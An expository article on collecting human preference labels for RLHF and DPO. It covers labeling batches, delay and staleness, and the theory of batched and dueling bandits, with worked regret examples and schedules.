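# Batch size and latency in collecting human feedback for preference learning

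## How human preferences are collected and used in training

Preference learning trains language models on human judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Each judgment is called a preference label, and the people who provide them, mostly paid contractors, are called labelers. Developers buy labels by the thousand and often receive them in batches, days or weeks after choosing which answers to compare. By then the model may have changed, and developers could not use any of the labels in a batch to choose its other comparisons. How much this matters depends on how developers use the labels in training.

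The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer in a suitable tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect preference labels on its answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and the training raises the probability of those that score well. Researchers call the language model in this step the policy because it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

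Researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had applied it to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human choices remain part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers on data platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers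 among the training data of GPT-5.6.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a model to explain things better to beginners, and one prompt asks it to explain compound interest to a twelve-year-old. Prompts like this can come from staff or from real use. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote the first prompts, and OpenAI later took most prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and allowed at most 200 prompts per user.

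The current model then generates two answers. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a formula with a worked sum on one run and a story about a savings account on the next. The answers need some variety because a choice between two near-identical ones provides hardly any information. For this reason, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) let their model draw from the five most probable tokens in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study. When they test the trained model, it always picks the most probable token.

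A labeler reads two answers and picks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but training often keeps only which answer won, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. The label is relative, so the chosen answer may still contain errors and just be less bad than the other. Labelers can also rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

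The developer has to decide whether to trust a label before adding it to the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labelers still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project agreed at the same rate, so the questions themselves, rather than careless work, probably cause much of the disagreement.

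### From choices to scores

Labels that pass the checks go to the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. Since labelers supply choices and not numbers, developers need an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

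$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a score difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

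The formula also gives an idea of how noisy the labels are. If every comparison were equally hard and labelers judged independently, two labelers who agree 73% of the time would each pick the favored answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters so that the choices labelers actually made become as probable as possible. In practice they minimize the average of this loss over all comparisons:

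$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model scores the story one point above the formula, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler picks the story and 1.31 when the labeler picks the formula. A label's effect on the score difference is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, so the surprising label (0.73) has more effect than the expected one (0.27). Once the reward model predicts a choice with 99% confidence, a label that confirms it changes almost nothing. A comparison may therefore stop being worth paying for within days if the reward model learns the likely answer from other labels.

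Pairs from one ranking share the same answers and the same labeler, so 36 of them give the reward model much less information than 36 separate comparisons would. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular examples instead of the general pattern. They solved the problem by processing all pairs from a prompt together.

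### From scores to a new policy

With the reward model in place, the developer can do without the labelers for a while. The policy generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for this step of InstructGPT came with no human labels at all. The usual aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

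$$\text{average score} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty the policy could drift toward kinds of answers that labelers have never compared, and the reward model's scores for those are unreliable.

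The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the story and the formula started out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, scoring the story one point higher makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the formula.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, scoring each answer by how much its probability has changed relative to the starting model. This replaces the reinforcement learning step but requires the same kind of preference labels.

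The new policy then generates the answers for the next comparisons, and the cycle starts again. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle can repeat indefinitely, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pipeline in production is "rarely a single pass", and developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

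### Bandits, duels and regret

Theorists study a much simpler form of this cycle called a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and learns only about the options it tries. For example, a learner might show each new reader one of three answers to the compound-interest prompt (the story, the formula or a one-line definition) and record the reader's rating out of ten. Showing a reader the definition improves the estimate of its average rating, but that reader might have been happier with the story.

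In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) traces this version to work by Yue and colleagues in 2009. If the story has a true score of 2, the formula 1 and the definition 0, all hidden from the learner, then under the Bradley–Terry model the story beats the formula 73% of the time and the definition 88% of the time. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, call the excess over 50% the gap, so the gap to the best answer is 0.23 for the formula and 0.38 for the definition. The regret of one comparison is the average gap of the two answers in it.

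| Comparison | Chance that the first wins | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Story against formula | 73% | 0.12 |
| Story against definition | 88% | 0.19 |
| Formula against definition | 73% | 0.31 |
| Story against itself | 50% | 0 |

Regret over a whole experiment is the sum of these losses, or the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. Suppose the learner can make 300 comparisons. If it has to fix them all in advance, no plan does better on average than comparing each of the three pairs 100 times, because there is no evidence yet to distinguish the answers. Its total regret is then about 61. If the learner can use results as they come in, 20 comparisons of each pair will probably give enough evidence to drop the definition, and another 60 between the story and the formula can show with fair confidence that the story is best. If the learner then stays with the story, its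 total regret is about 19.

The last row of the table makes little sense for a labeling project, since nobody pays a labeler to compare an answer with itself. It makes more sense for a search engine or a chatbot, where the customers do the comparing and should see good results. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) also studied a milder measure, which is zero whenever at least one of the two options is the best. In the example, this measure is above zero only when the formula is compared with the definition. A developer who cares only about the finished model may not mind even that comparison, and the fixed plan, with 100 comparisons of every pair, would identify the story as the best option about as reliably as the adaptive plan.

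In real training, each step brings a new prompt, and the best option can differ from prompt to prompt. Theorists call this a contextual dueling bandit. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) applies this setting to choosing which of several language models should handle a query: the learner receives the query, picks two models and observes which response wins. RLHF contains two bandit problems. In one, the payoff comes from people, which makes it slow and expensive. The other is the reinforcement learning step, which Ouyang and colleagues call a bandit environment. There the reward model provides the payoff immediately and at little cost.

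### Questions asked one at a time

The learner in the example reduced its regret because it could see results before choosing the next pair. Most of the theory assumes that a learner can do this after every answer. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier work on dueling bandits had covered only this case, and the assumption is still common. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyzes an online form of RLHF in which the learner refits the reward model after each observation, so the policy used for the hundredth question reflects the first 99 answers.

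Offline RLHF is at the opposite extreme. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as learning from an existing dataset without being able to collect more data. Rafailov and colleagues observed that preference learning typically works offline, from a fixed batch, whereas a contextual dueling bandit receives labels as it learns.

In a labeling operation that runs for months, the developer can react to results only occasionally, because the data come from "batches sent to human annotators", as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it. Asking one question at a time would take too long. If a comparison takes five minutes, 30,000 of them in a row take 2,500 hours, or more than three months of labeling around the clock, not counting the time to update the model after each one. Forty labelers working in parallel need about eight working days,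 but forty questions are then open at any moment, and none can be chosen using the answers to the other 39. Vendors that deliver labels weekly, as Lambert describes, add to the delay.

Asghari and colleagues report a large advantage for online over offline collection, but even they gather 64 choices between updates, and their choices come from a simulator that answers immediately. With human labelers, thousands of questions may go out before the first answer comes back. The question is how much large batches and delayed answers hurt learning, and when cheaper or better labels make up for the loss.

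## Batch size, number of rounds, delay and staleness

Developers who complain of slow feedback may mean that they have to send out 20,000 comparisons at a time, that 500 labels take three weeks to come back, or that the labels are for answers their model would no longer give. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Tracking four quantities helps tell them apart: the size of a labeling batch, the number of rounds, the delay before a label is usable, and the staleness of the answers that labelers compared.

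### Batches and rounds

A labeling batch is a set of comparisons that the developer chooses before seeing any of their results. A round is one cycle of choosing a batch, getting its labels and updating the model. A project that buys $T$ labels in equal batches of $b$ has

$$M = \frac{T}{b}$$

rounds. With 60,000 labels, that means 12 rounds for batches of 5,000 and 120 rounds for batches of 500. Offline collection has a single round, and a learner that updates after every answer has $T$ rounds. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call the range in between low-adaptive.

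For a given $T$, $b$ and $M$ determine each other. But theorists study what happens as $T$ grows, so it matters whether $b$ or $M$ stays fixed. Ten rounds mean batches of 6,000 in a project with 60,000 labels, but 60,000 in a project with 600,000. *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) states its results in terms of batch size and warns that they are not comparable with earlier results stated in terms of the number of batches.

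In practice, batches are seldom the same size. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes 14 weekly batches totaling over a million comparisons, or more than 70,000 a week on average. Later batches were generally larger because Meta kept adding labelers and the labelers became faster with practice.

A batch of 10,000 labels is large for a developer who has 1,000 labels but small for one who has a million. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, therefore divide the size of each batch by the number of observations before it and use the largest ratio to measure how hard a schedule is. If the first two batches have 1,000 labels each and every later batch is twice as large as the one before, the ratio is 1 from the second batch on, and the project reaches 64,000 labels in seven rounds. Equal batches of 1,000 would take 64 rounds.

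### Delay in days and in questions

Delay is the interval between asking a question and being able to use its answer. Developers can measure it in days, which matter for deadlines, or by the number of further questions they ask in the meantime. The number of questions is more informative about learning, because the developer had to choose each one without the missing answer.

Batching causes delay even when labelers answer instantly. Suppose the questions in a batch go out one after another and the developer can use the answers only once the batch is complete. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits*, note that the first answer then waits for $b-1$ further questions, the second for $b-2$, and the last for none. The average wait is

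$$\frac{0+1+\dots+(b-1)}{b} = \frac{b-1}{2},$$

or about half a batch. In a batch of 5,000, the average answer waits for about 2,500 further questions, which is half a day if labelers get through 5,000 a day. The time for checking the labels and updating the model comes on top.

A constant delay works differently. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, describe both cases with one function, $\mathrm{fb}[t]$, the number of the last question whose answer the learner can use when choosing question $t$. For batches of $b$ and for a constant delay of $d$ questions, it is

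$$\mathrm{fb}[t] = \left\lfloor \frac{t-1}{b} \right\rfloor b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{fb}[t] = \max(t-d,\,0).$$

The brackets in the first formula mean rounding down. If $b$ and $d$ are both 1,000, a learner with batches can use 2,000 answers when choosing question 2,001, while a learner with a constant delay can use only 1,001. At question 3,000 both can use 2,000. The largest number of missing answers is the same for both, but the constant delay leaves twice as many missing on average. A developer planning a schedule should probably account for this factor of two, even though theorists often ignore such factors.

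Han and colleagues distinguish delays that learners cause by choosing large batches from delays imposed from outside. A developer can shorten the first kind by ordering smaller batches, but smaller batches don't reduce a vendor's fixed processing time. Sometimes the developer doesn't control the batches either. Qiao and Wu give the example of a crowdsourcing platform that returns labels after quality checks of unpredictable length.

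A batch also isn't complete until its slowest task is finished. *CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined about 60,000 tasks in which crowd workers labeled summaries of medical papers. The median completion time was four minutes, but the 90th percentile was more than an hour. If one task in ten takes over an hour, independently of the others, a batch of 22 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that does.

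### Labels in transit

When labels flow steadily, the number of questions open at once is

$$\text{questions outstanding} = \text{labels per day} \times \text{turnaround in days}.$$

At 5,000 labels a day and two days' turnaround, 10,000 questions are always waiting for answers, by Little's law from queueing theory. The developer therefore chooses each new question without the answers to the previous 10,000, and chooses the first 10,000 without any answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to automatically scored answers that wait in a pool until the training program uses them.

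The formula shows why higher throughput doesn't necessarily make feedback faster. If a vendor hires more labelers to go from 5,000 to 10,000 labels a day at the same two-day turnaround, the delay is still two days, but measured in open questions it doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. If the vendor instead uses the extra labelers to cut the turnaround to one day at 5,000 labels a day, the number of open questions falls to 5,000.

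Some queries must always be awaiting answers, or labelers will run out of work. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, kept at least 1,000 queries with the labelers at any time. An operation that handles 5,000 labels a day could manage with 1,000 outstanding queries only if labelers returned answers in less than five hours.

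Turnaround times also vary, so answers can arrive out of order. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that when delays are independent draws from one distribution, the expected number of missing answers is at most the average delay, measured in questions. Suppose nine answers in ten come back after 1,000 further questions and the tenth after 11,000. The average delay is 2,000, so in a steady flow about 2,000 answers are missing at any time, about 1,100 of them from the slow tenth.

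### Staleness

Staleness is how much the model has changed since it generated the answers that labelers compared. If the developer doesn't train the model while labels come in for three weeks, the answers stay current, but one night of heavy training can make them unrepresentative of what the model now produces.

It is therefore better to measure an answer's lag in model updates than in days. Li and colleagues define this lag as the number of the model version now in training minus the number of the version that produced the answer. They divide it into the part that builds up while the model writes the answer and the part that builds up while the finished answer waits. With human labelers, nearly all of the lag comes from waiting, since a model writes an answer in seconds or minutes.

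Some updates barely change the model, though, so Li and colleagues also measure the change directly. They take the tokens the model wrote before an update and average the absolute difference between each token's log-probability under the old version and the new one. A token whose probability falls from 50% to 25%, for example, has a difference of 0.69. Their experiments use automated training on mathematics problems, but a developer could compute the same average for a human-labeled comparison if the old log-probabilities were saved.

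The number of deliveries from the vendor doesn't show how stale the labels are either. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints* (Wang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) compares a learner that fixes its update times in advance with one that decides during learning when to change its policy. A developer using the second approach might receive 60 daily deliveries and change the model only six times. Labels that arrive between two changes don't get staler until the model next changes.

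Practitioners call data on-policy when staleness is low. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as preference pairs generated by the model in training or by a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version). How recent the checkpoint must be is a matter of judgment, but a limit measured in updates or log-probabilities would make more sense than one measured in weeks.

### Labeling batches and mini-batches

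In machine learning, "batch" can also mean the examples used in one gradient step, which is a small adjustment of the model's parameters. The size of this batch, called a mini-batch, need not be related to the size of a labeling batch. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on 60,000 labeled summaries, they used mini-batches of 32, so one pass through the data took 1,875 steps, none of which required a new label.

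In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, the online and periodic methods both process prompts in groups of 64, but their labeling batches differ in size. The online method updates the model after every group, so its labeling batch and mini-batch are the same. The periodic method collects 400 groups from one version of the model, so its labeling batch is 25,600 prompts, and collecting 200,000 choices takes about eight rounds.

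When the policy learns directly from the labeled answers, as in DPO, splitting a labeling batch into mini-batches creates staleness even if every label comes back instantly. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an automated experiment in which a frozen copy of the model answers up to 4,096 prompts, and training then uses the answers to 32 prompts at a time. The first mini-batch is up to date, but by the 128th, the model has been updated 127 times since it wrote the answers. Similarly, a DPO run on 25,600 new comparisons in mini-batches of 64 would end on answers that are 399 updates old.

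Fitting a separate reward model doesn't have this effect, because the policy doesn't change during fitting. The gap appears later, when reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

### Four schedules compared

The table compares four ways of collecting 60,000 labels. The third column gives the average number of further questions sent before an answer is usable, ignoring the time for checks and updates.

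| Schedule | Rounds | Average delay in questions | Time until labels arrive | Staleness on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 20,000, labeled overnight | 3 | about 10,000 | 12 hours | none if training pauses |
| Batches of 500, three weeks each | 120 | about 250 | 3 weeks | none if training pauses |
| Steady stream of 1,000 a day, ten days' turnaround | no fixed number | about 10,000 | 10 days | ten days of updates |
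| Batches of 5,000 on answers from a six-month-old model, labeled in a day | 12 | about 2,500 | 1 day | six months of updates |

The overnight schedule has the fastest labelers but the fewest chances to adapt. In the steady stream, an answer takes 20 times as long to come back, but the average number of missing answers is the same. The stream has no natural batch size because the developer can update the model whenever an answer arrives. Even so, the developer sends any 10,000 consecutive questions before receiving the first of their answers.

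Small batches with a three-week turnaround leave few answers missing, but running 120 of them one after another would take 360 weeks, nearly seven years. Few companies would leave a model unchanged for even three weeks. If they train it on other data in the meantime, such as mathematics problems, the labels may be stale when they arrive, even though no other labels have come in since the last round.

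The last schedule occurs whenever a developer buys new labels for old answers or uses a public dataset. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, labelers compared answers from 17 models that were popular when the work began in August 2024. A developer who trains a different model on these labels has no updates to count between the old models and the new one. The developer can still check the probability that the new model assigns to the old answers, but faster labeling would not raise it.

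### Overlapping rounds

When each round starts only after the previous one is finished, labelers sit idle while the developer checks the results, updates the model and chooses new questions. If labelers need seven days for a batch of 5,000 questions and the developer then needs two, each round takes nine days and 12 rounds take 108 days.

The developer can avoid the idle time by choosing the next batch while labelers are still working on the current one. The 12 batches then take 84 days of labeling plus two days for the final update. But the developer has to choose each batch without the results of the one before it. For example, the developer chooses the third batch with the results of the first but not the second, and chooses the first two with no results. The average question therefore misses about $1.5b$ answers instead of $0.5b$, because it misses the whole previous batch as well as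 half of its own.

Making batches a third as large would bring the average number of answers missing per question back to where it was. In the example, labelers would finish about 1,670 comparisons in two and a third days, just enough time for the developer's two days of work on the previous batch. The labelers would never be idle, but the developer would have to update the model three times as often. The calculation fails if each batch has a long fixed turnaround regardless of its size.

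With such a turnaround, several batches can be open at once. If the developer with the three-week turnaround sends 500 questions every day, all 60,000 labels arrive in about 20 weeks instead of 360. At any time 21 batches and 10,500 questions are open, so the schedule behaves like the steady stream. If answers come back at different speeds, one update may also mix results from many batches. *Smooth Sequential Optimisation with Delayed Feedback* (2021) describes this for online services that update before their slowest responses arrive.

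Haas and colleagues built CLAMShell, a system for fast labeling by crowd workers that overlaps labeling with retraining. It retrains its model continually in the background and picks each new batch with the latest finished version, so nobody waits for an update. They found that using a slightly outdated model had no significant effect on how quickly the model learned. But their tasks were easier to overlap than preference learning. Workers labeled pictures from a fixed collection, such as handwritten digits, so an outdated model could at worst pick a less useful picture. In preference learning, the model also writes the answers that labelers compare, so an outdated model affects the content of the questions as well as their selection.

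## What a learner loses when results come in a few rounds

A developer who will see results only three or four times has to decide how many questions to ask before each look. Asking too few leaves the results too noisy to act on, while asking too many wastes questions on options that an earlier look would have ruled out. Theorists call this the batched bandit problem, and for simple cases they have worked out almost exactly how much a learner loses by having only a few rounds. The loss is smaller than one might expect if the batches are the right sizes.

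### The two-round case

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups because they can't wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next. In their version, the learner asks $T$ questions in $M$ batches, and each question tries one of two options with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the gap $\Delta$ between the two averages, multiplied by the number of times the learner tries the worse option.

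With two batches, the learner splits the first $n$ questions evenly between the options and then commits to the one with the better average for the rest, because results from exploring in the last batch would come too late to use. The learner only has to choose $n$.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the first batch costs at most an amount of order $n$. The second batch costs something only if the learner commits to the wrong option. After $n$ questions, the random error in the averages is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A much larger gap would be obvious by then, and a much smaller one would do little harm. The dangerous gap is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where the learner may well choose wrongly and then lose $1/\sqrt{n}$ on each of nearly $T$ questions. In the worst case, regret is therefore of order

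$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A larger first batch raises the first term and lowers the second. The two terms are equal when $n = T^{2/3}$, which makes the regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With a million questions, the learner should use about 10,000 of them to explore and can expect a worst-case regret of about 10,000.

A fully adaptive learner loses only about $\sqrt{T}$ in total, or 1,000 when $T$ is one million. It loses the most when the gap between options is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is too small to detect even with all $T$ questions. It then loses about $1/\sqrt{T}$ each time it chooses the worse option, which adds up to at most about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ questions. It detects larger gaps early enough to stop choosing the worse option.

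### What each extra round buys

A third batch allows a smaller first one, because the learner no longer has to commit after it. If the first two batches end after $t_1$ and $t_2$ questions, the possible losses are $t_1$, $t_2/\sqrt{t_1}$ and $T/\sqrt{t_2}$. The middle term is the cost of a gap that is just too small to notice at $t_1$, so that the learner keeps exploring until $t_2$. All three are equal when $t_1 = T^{4/7}$ and $t_2 = T^{6/7}$. Continuing in the same way gives the worst-case regret for $M$ rounds:

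$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this works out as follows.

| Rounds | Worst-case regret | Questions asked before each look at the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | no look before the end |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 |
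| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | every question |

The logarithmic factors in the guarantee of Perchet and colleagues would raise the figures for three, four and five rounds by 45% to 80%, and their proofs include sizable constants. Perchet and colleagues also show that no method can beat this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

Most of the benefit comes from the second and third rounds. The regret exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ by a factor of $T^{1/(2(2^M-1))}$, which for a million questions is 10 with two rounds, 2.7 with three and 1.6 with four. Each extra round reduces this factor to roughly its square root, so it approaches 1 quickly even when $T$ is large. The number of rounds needed to come within a constant factor of full adaptivity grows only like $\log\log T$, from about four for a million questions to about five for a trillion.

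These figures depend on batches growing from round to round. If a developer divides a million questions into five equal batches, the first one contains 200,000, and half of those go to the worse option however bad it is. The loss from that batch can be up to 100,000. With equal batches, the loss shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds, so reducing it to $\sqrt{T}$ would take about 1,000 rounds.

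Perchet and colleagues also compared their schedules with UCB2, an older algorithm that updates its plan many more times, in simulations with average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.6. With normally distributed payoffs and between 10,000 and 40,000 questions, five growing batches had lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50. UCB2 did better in most of the other tests, so the extra rounds had some value, but they can take a long time. In a medical study that measures outcomes after six months, the growing batches would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches, or 28 years.

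### Easy problems need more rounds

The worst-case rate bounds regret at the gap that produces the most regret, but many comparisons are much easier. If the gap is 0.5, a fully adaptive learner can find the better option within a few dozen questions, and its regret is of order $(\log T)/\Delta$, which is about 28 for a million questions. Under the five-round schedule in the table, the learner asks 1,250 questions before seeing any results, and that first round alone adds about 310 to its regret. This is small compared with a million questions, but it is 11 times the adaptive learner's regret.

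To do nearly as well as possible for every gap, the learner must check the results soon after the gap becomes detectable, whether that happens early or late. The natural schedule is geometric, with each check coming after $q$ times as many questions as the one before, so the learner explores for at most about $q$ times as long as necessary. Getting from one question to $T$ in $M$ steps requires $q = T^{1/M}$, so regret can be up to $T^{1/M}$ times that of a fully adaptive learner. With a million questions, this factor is 1,000 for two rounds, 100 for three, 10 for six and 2 for twenty. Keeping it constant as $T$ grows takes on the order of $\log T$ rounds.

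### Batched successive elimination

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended these results from two options to any number $K$. Their algorithm, batched successive elimination, works like this:

1. All $K$ options start as active.
2. In every batch except the last, the learner tries each active option equally often.
3. At the end of the batch, the learner computes the average payoff of each active option. It drops every option whose average is at least $\sqrt{\gamma \log(TK)/\tau}$ below the best one, where $\tau$ is the number of times it has tried each active option so far and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how cautious it is.
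4. In the last batch, the learner uses only the active option with the highest average.

The algorithm can follow either of two schedules, where $t_m$ is the total number of questions asked before the $m$-th look at the answers. The schedule $t_m = a\sqrt{t_{m-1}}$ gives the best worst-case rate, and $t_m = b\,t_{m-1}$ gives a rate that adjusts to the gaps between options. The constants $a$ and $b$ are chosen so that the last batch ends at $T$. With $K$ options, the worst-case regret grows as the same power of $T$ as with two, multiplied by $\sqrt{K}$ and logarithmic factors.

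In the earlier example of three explanations of compound interest, suppose 60% of readers like the story and 50% like each of the other two. With 50,000 readers and three rounds, the worst-case schedule puts the first check of the results after about 480 readers. Each explanation then has about 160 ratings, and with $\gamma = 1$, the value in the paper's experiments, the margin for dropping one is 0.27. The true difference of 0.1 is too small, so all three stay. By the second check, after about 10,700 readers, the margin has shrunk to 0.06, and the learner almost certainly drops both weaker explanations. Two-thirds of those 10,700 readers saw a weaker explanation, so the total regret is about 710. Showing the three explanations equally often to all 50,000 readers would give a regret of about 3,300.

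The proof requires $\gamma$ to be at least 12, which makes the margin about three and a half times as wide. With that value, all three answers would usually remain candidates until the last batch, when the learner would commit to the story anyway. In experiments with these payoffs, Gao and colleagues found that an algorithm limited to four batches performed nearly as well as one with no limit on rounds.

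### Choosing batch sizes along the way

In the worst case, choosing the size of each batch after seeing the previous results hardly reduces the number of rounds needed. At the end of a batch, either one option is clearly better and the learner can stop exploring, or no difference is visible yet. In the second case, the learner knows only that the gap must be small, and it could have planned for that in advance.

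This intuition is difficult to prove because no single problem is hard for every way of choosing batch sizes. Gao and colleagues therefore fix the learner's method first and then construct a problem that is hard for it. Their lower bound for flexible sizes is weaker than the one for fixed sizes by a factor of $M^2$, which is minor when $M$ is at most about $\log T$. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) shows that flexible sizes again have essentially the same worst-case behavior as fixed ones when the options form a continuous range and their payoffs vary smoothly. The required number of rounds is again of order $\log\log T$.

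Flexible sizes can still help when some options are much worse than others. In the algorithm of Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, the learner tries each surviving option about $T^{i/M}$ times in batch $i$, so dropping options makes the next batch smaller. They prove that the expected regret is at most

$$9\,T^{1/M}\,\ln(2KTM)\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

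where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one. With a number of rounds of order $\log T$, the factor $T^{1/M}$ is a constant, and the bound matches the best rate for a fully adaptive learner. Gao and colleagues had $K$ divided by the smallest gap in place of the sum. With 100 options, one of them 0.01 below the best and the other 98 a full point below, the sum is 198, while $K$ divided by the smallest gap is 10,000. Such cases are common enough in practice, since most of a long list of candidates tends to be obviously bad.

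Qiao and Wu cover schedules that a vendor imposes. Let $\alpha$ be the largest ratio of a batch's size to the amount of data collected before it, where the first batch's ratio is its full size because no data precede it. They guarantee a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{\alpha K T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For fixed gaps, their guarantee worsens by a factor of up to $\alpha^2$, and they construct problems where every learner loses at least $\alpha^{3/2}$ times the usual amount. A developer with an imposed schedule should therefore worry most about a large first batch and about any later batch that is much larger than all the data before it.

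### Why two rounds are not enough in linear bandits

So far, the learner could find out nothing about one option by trying another. In a linear bandit, each option has $d$ known features, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all options, so every result helps estimate every payoff. This setting is closer to reward modeling, which also uses labels on some responses to score others.

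Trying an obviously bad option can be the best way to explore. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) gives an example with two features. Option A has the features (1, 0), option B has (0, 1) and option C has (0.99, 0.02). The true weights are 1 and 0, so the average payoffs are 1, 0 and 0.99. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling A from C by trying them takes on the order of 10,000 questions. But C can be better than A only if the second weight is more than half the first. Trying B measures the second weight directly, so a few dozen questions about B can be enough to rule out C. Algorithms that concentrate on options that might still be the best soon stop trying B and do worse later.

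As $T$ grows, the smallest possible regret on each problem is a constant, specific to that problem, times $\log T$. An algorithm that reaches this constant is called asymptotically optimal. Ren and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs at least three batches on some problems. With two, the learner has to do all its exploring in the first batch, but the right mix of options depends on the weights, which it doesn't know yet. A small first batch leaves too much risk of committing to the wrong option, while a batch large enough to be safe contains the wrong mix.

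Three batches can be enough. One algorithm uses a very small first batch to roughly estimate the weights. In the second batch, it explores in nearly the best proportions and tests whether there is a clear winner. If so, it commits to that option in the third batch. Otherwise, it continues with more rounds of elimination. In experiments with five features and nine options, it needed three batches and had about the same regret as another algorithm that changed its plan more than 100,000 times. A simpler elimination method used about four batches but had much higher regret.

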